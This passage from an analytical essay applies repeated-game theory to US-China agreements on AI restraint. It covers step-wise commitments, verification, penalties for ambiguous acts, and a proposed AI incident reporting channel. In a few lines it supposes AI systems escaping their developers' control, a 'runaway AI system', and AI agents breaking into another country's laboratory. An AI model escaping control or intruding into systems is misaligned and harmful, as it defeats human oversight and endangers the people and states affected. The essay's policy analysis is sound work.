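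The advice fails if any lead is immediately decisive or if the response would be too dangerous to carry out. It can also backfire if faster checks produce many more false alarms.

### Dividing a commitment into steps

Oye cites a suggestion by Thomas Schelling and Robert Axelrod to divide large exchanges into small ones. His example is a sale of a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion. If the buyer pays everything in advance, the seller may keep the money and the oil. If they split the sale into many small payments and deliveries, whoever cheats gains one instalment and loses the rest of the deal.

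Suppose the United States and China agree to place their largest AI data centres under joint inspection. For each 1% of the deal, a country gains 2 if both comply and 4 if it alone cheats, compared with abandoning the deal. (These are the standard payoffs of 3 and 5, minus the 1 each country gets when both race.) If they carry out the whole deal at once, each gains 200 if both comply, but a country that cheats alone gains 400, so both cheat.

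Ten equal steps do not solve the problem if nothing follows the tenth. Neither country then has anything to lose by cheating on the last step, and the reasoning works backwards to the first. One solution is for each step to cover a fixed share, f, of whatever remains, so that there is always something left to lose. Each step is then 1 − f times the size of the previous one. As with growing payoffs, the change in size multiplies the discount factor, and the grim-trigger condition becomes

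**δ(1 − f) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the standard payoffs, the right side is 0.5.

| δ per step | Largest workable step, as a share of what remains | Steps needed to complete 90% of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 29% | 7 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 13 |
| 0.55 | 9% | 25 |
| 0.5 or less | None | Never |

Small steps give each country future cooperation to lose if it cheats, but that is not enough to restrain a government that cares very little about the future. The exact step sizes depend on payoffs that nobody knows, so the practical advice is to start with smaller steps than seem necessary.

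Small steps also limit what a country loses by trusting the wrong rival. In an earlier example, with δ at 0.8 and S at −5, a government needed to be 50% confident in its rival before holding back. If the first round covers only a tenth of the activity, the government risks 0.6 instead of 6, and about 7% confidence is enough. This assumes that a rival who complies in the first round will also comply later, but a more calculating rival could comply at first and cheat when the stakes are higher.

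Divided governments can use small steps because a president may be able to take one without a treaty, although opponents can try to block each later step. This approach fails when a step is decisive or cannot be divided. For instance, a company cannot publish a tenth of a dangerous model's weights as a trial. Gradual commitments may also take too long if AI is advancing quickly.

### Threats near a decisive prize

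The threat of later punishment weakens as a decisive prize comes near, because a cheater may win before the punishment begins. RAND's model gives this result when AGI is close, as do the examples where T suddenly jumps. Governments that want to rely on threats should therefore try to reach an agreement early, even if they don't know when the prize will come within reach.

As a partial remedy, Oye suggests linking the prize to other issues on which the countries expect to keep dealing with each other. A government tempted to devalue its currency once, for example, might refrain if it would lose a continuing trade arrangement as a result. The United States and China could make similar links through chips and rare earths. But a country that expected AI to bring lasting military superiority might not fear a trade war.

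Even when threats weaken, both governments may hold back out of fear for themselves if the danger of a race rises along with the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unconditional racing stops being an equilibrium when the danger is high enough and progress is visible. The lesson that threats weaken holds only if the prize is decisive, because otherwise the losing country can still retaliate.

### Limiting the loss from being cheated

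A country that would suffer less from being cheated needs less confidence in its rival, so reducing that vulnerability is useful whichever equilibrium the rival has in mind. It also helps against mistakes and unauthorised acts, because better-protected networks limit the damage from an attack by an army, a company or a runaway AI system.

However, some forms of protection make cheating easier. A paused country might keep a large reserve of chips to restart quickly if betrayed. Suppose this raised S from −5 to 0 but also raised T from 5 to 10, since the same chips could power a secret training run. The reserve would make restraint harder overall, because the minimum δ at which holding back is the better bet would stay at 0.8, while the grim-trigger threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.78.

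Oye describes the opposite problem. A country can make its promises more believable by giving up its own means of cheating, but this may leave it more vulnerable. His example is a country that specialises its economy to show its commitment to free trade and then depends on other countries to keep their markets open. Defensive weapons can avoid the dilemma by reducing both the owner's gain from a surprise attack and the rival's fear of one. For AI, security against the theft of model weights is probably closer to a defensive weapon than a reserve of chips is.

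### Expectations and evidence

Restraint does not begin on its own, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in most of these models. In Gan's game, racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries accept an agreement and pay for inspections, so each might sign and then secretly advance, expecting the other to do the same. Talks, public limits and a shared starting date can help each government expect the other to hold back.

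Shared expectations are fragile when leaders change, because a new president may not feel bound by an understanding the last one reached. New technology can also make an agreed limit obsolete. Talking cannot produce lasting restraint where restraint is not an equilibrium, such as when one government prefers the race or expects to win before anyone can punish it.

The two governments also need evidence that both can see. Under the conditions Cavounidis and colleagues study, threats based on private reports cannot sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma unless the players know their discount factors exactly. Shared evidence avoids this problem and helps leaders show a sceptical ministry or legislature what happened.

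This advice fails if the evidence cannot show who cheated, or if collecting it would expose too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan cites their work but leaves this risk out of the model. Joint inspections are also slower than spying, so governments may have to use intelligence to detect possible cheating and inspections to establish the facts.

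### Penalties for ambiguous acts

Penalties that end after a few rounds can preserve an agreement when an agency or company acts without permission. No one can calculate the ideal penalty without knowing the payoffs, but governments could begin with a mild one and increase it after repeated incidents.

A clear list of forbidden acts means that fewer cases need a penalty. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. Oye notes that the list made it unnecessary to retaliate against sales of anything else.

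Limited penalties fail when a single excused breach, such as a training run that might win the race, could be decisive.

In the table, "partly" means that the advice still points in the right direction but needs a qualification described above.

| Lesson | Divided governments and independent companies | Unknown payoffs and discount factors | Many equilibria | A changing game | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
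| Detect and answer cheating before a breakout succeeds | Survives | Survives | Partly | Partly | Any lead is decisive at once, or the response is too dangerous |
| Divide commitments into small steps | Partly | Partly | Survives | Partly | One step is decisive or cannot be divided |
| Expect threats to weaken near a decisive prize | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | The loser can still retaliate effectively |
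| Reduce the loss from being cheated | Survives | Survives | Survives | Partly | The protection also makes cheating easier |
| Build shared expectations | Partly | Partly | Survives | Partly | Restraint is not an equilibrium |
| Keep evidence common to both sides | Survives | Survives | Survives | Partly | The evidence does not identify the cheater, or exposes too much |
| Answer ambiguous acts with limited penalties | Survives | Partly | Survives | Partly | One excused breach could be decisive |

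### Advice that does not survive

The numerical thresholds in repeated-game models cannot forecast whether the United States or China will keep an agreement. The threshold of 0.5 for the discount factor δ comes from tournament payoffs, and nobody has measured the American or Chinese equivalents. The formula can still show that cooperation requires more patience when the temptation to defect is larger.

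Computed treaty lifetimes are even less reliable because they combine many uncertain inputs. The table shows how far the last month of cooperation moves when one part of Gan's example changes.

| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader expects 45% of the control in a race, instead of 50% | 25.7 |
| The leader expects 55% | 10.8 |
| The leader expects 60% | 2.9 |
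| Computing power doubles every three months, instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The risks come from a scenario where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe | 0.1 |

A change of five percentage points in a government's share of control after a future AI race moves the date by about seven or eight months, and no government could estimate its share that precisely. The underlying pattern is more robust. In every comparison Gan makes between more similar rivals, the response window shrinks during the pause unless there was no window to begin with.

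Patience does not always help, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that it favours pacing when the hazard keeps rising during a race, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold, patience does not affect which of their two basic strategies, racing or pacing, is an equilibrium. In other models, patience does harm by prolonging the bargaining over terms or by giving a declining power more reason to fight now.

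Tit-for-tat is not a good general prescription. It works best when each side can recognise cheating and control its own response, and Oye doubts that governments always can. He also points out that an unchanging policy may win domestic support more easily than one that shifts with the rival's behaviour. With more players, retaliation can also hurt countries that complied. If a third country broke an AI agreement and the United States responded by racing, China would be endangered despite having complied, and might start racing as well.

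### What an AI incident channel could do

The planned channel for reporting AI incidents is a useful test of these lessons because both governments have agreed to create it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and left chip export controls out of the proposal. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

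The channel is a small step. It requires neither country to slow down, and a dispute over chips need not block it if the two countries keep it separate from export controls. It could also build shared expectations if officials used it regularly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. A related dialogue could give officials more to discuss. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight.

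The channel's most direct use would be to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Washington could tell Beijing about the break-in, identify the systems involved and explain how the company was stopping them.

The earlier false-alarm example gives a rough idea of how much the channel would help. When two rounds of racing followed each incident, the agreement was worth 27.1 to each country. If explanations through the channel resolved half of these incidents, it would be worth 28.4. Under grim trigger, where punishment is permanent, the value would rise from 20.7 to 23.8. In this example, replacing permanent punishment with a short penalty helps more than adding the channel does.

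The channel would do harm if a government could use it to excuse deliberate cheating. With T at 5 and two rounds of punishment, a government would gain by cheating if its false explanation were more than about 32% likely to succeed. Explanations therefore need evidence that the other government can check.

The channel could not help with several of the other lessons. It would not reveal a secret training run or restore the force of threats that a decisive prize had weakened. A warning might help a country protect its networks from a runaway system, but it would not keep that country from falling behind a rival that cheated. Although both governments would have the same text, a message from Washington would still give only Washington's account.

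### What the channel would need

The first addition should be a definition of a reportable incident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An AI equivalent might cover an agent that breaks into another country's systems, a model that escapes its developer's control, or the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

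The AI channel also needs someone to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two governments have since agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI channel would need round-the-clock technical staff, a reply deadline and a link to the military line in case an incident affected weapons. Regular drills would show whether messages reached people with the authority to act.

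Explanations would be believable only if companies preserved records of what their systems did and experts from both countries could examine those records. The records could omit details that would help someone copy a system. The experts might still disagree, but both governments would at least be arguing about the same evidence.

Finally, reporting has to be better for a government than staying silent. Let F be the penalty for a reported incident, H the penalty for one that the government hid, and d the chance that the other country discovers a hidden incident. If penalties are all that matter, a government reports when

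**F ≤ d × H.**

If China could discover one hidden incident in four, the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be at least four times the penalty for reporting it. If China could discover none, the United States would report only incidents that carried no penalty. The two governments would therefore need ways to detect incidents independently, such as monitoring attacks on their own networks and protecting employees who report incidents their companies have hidden.
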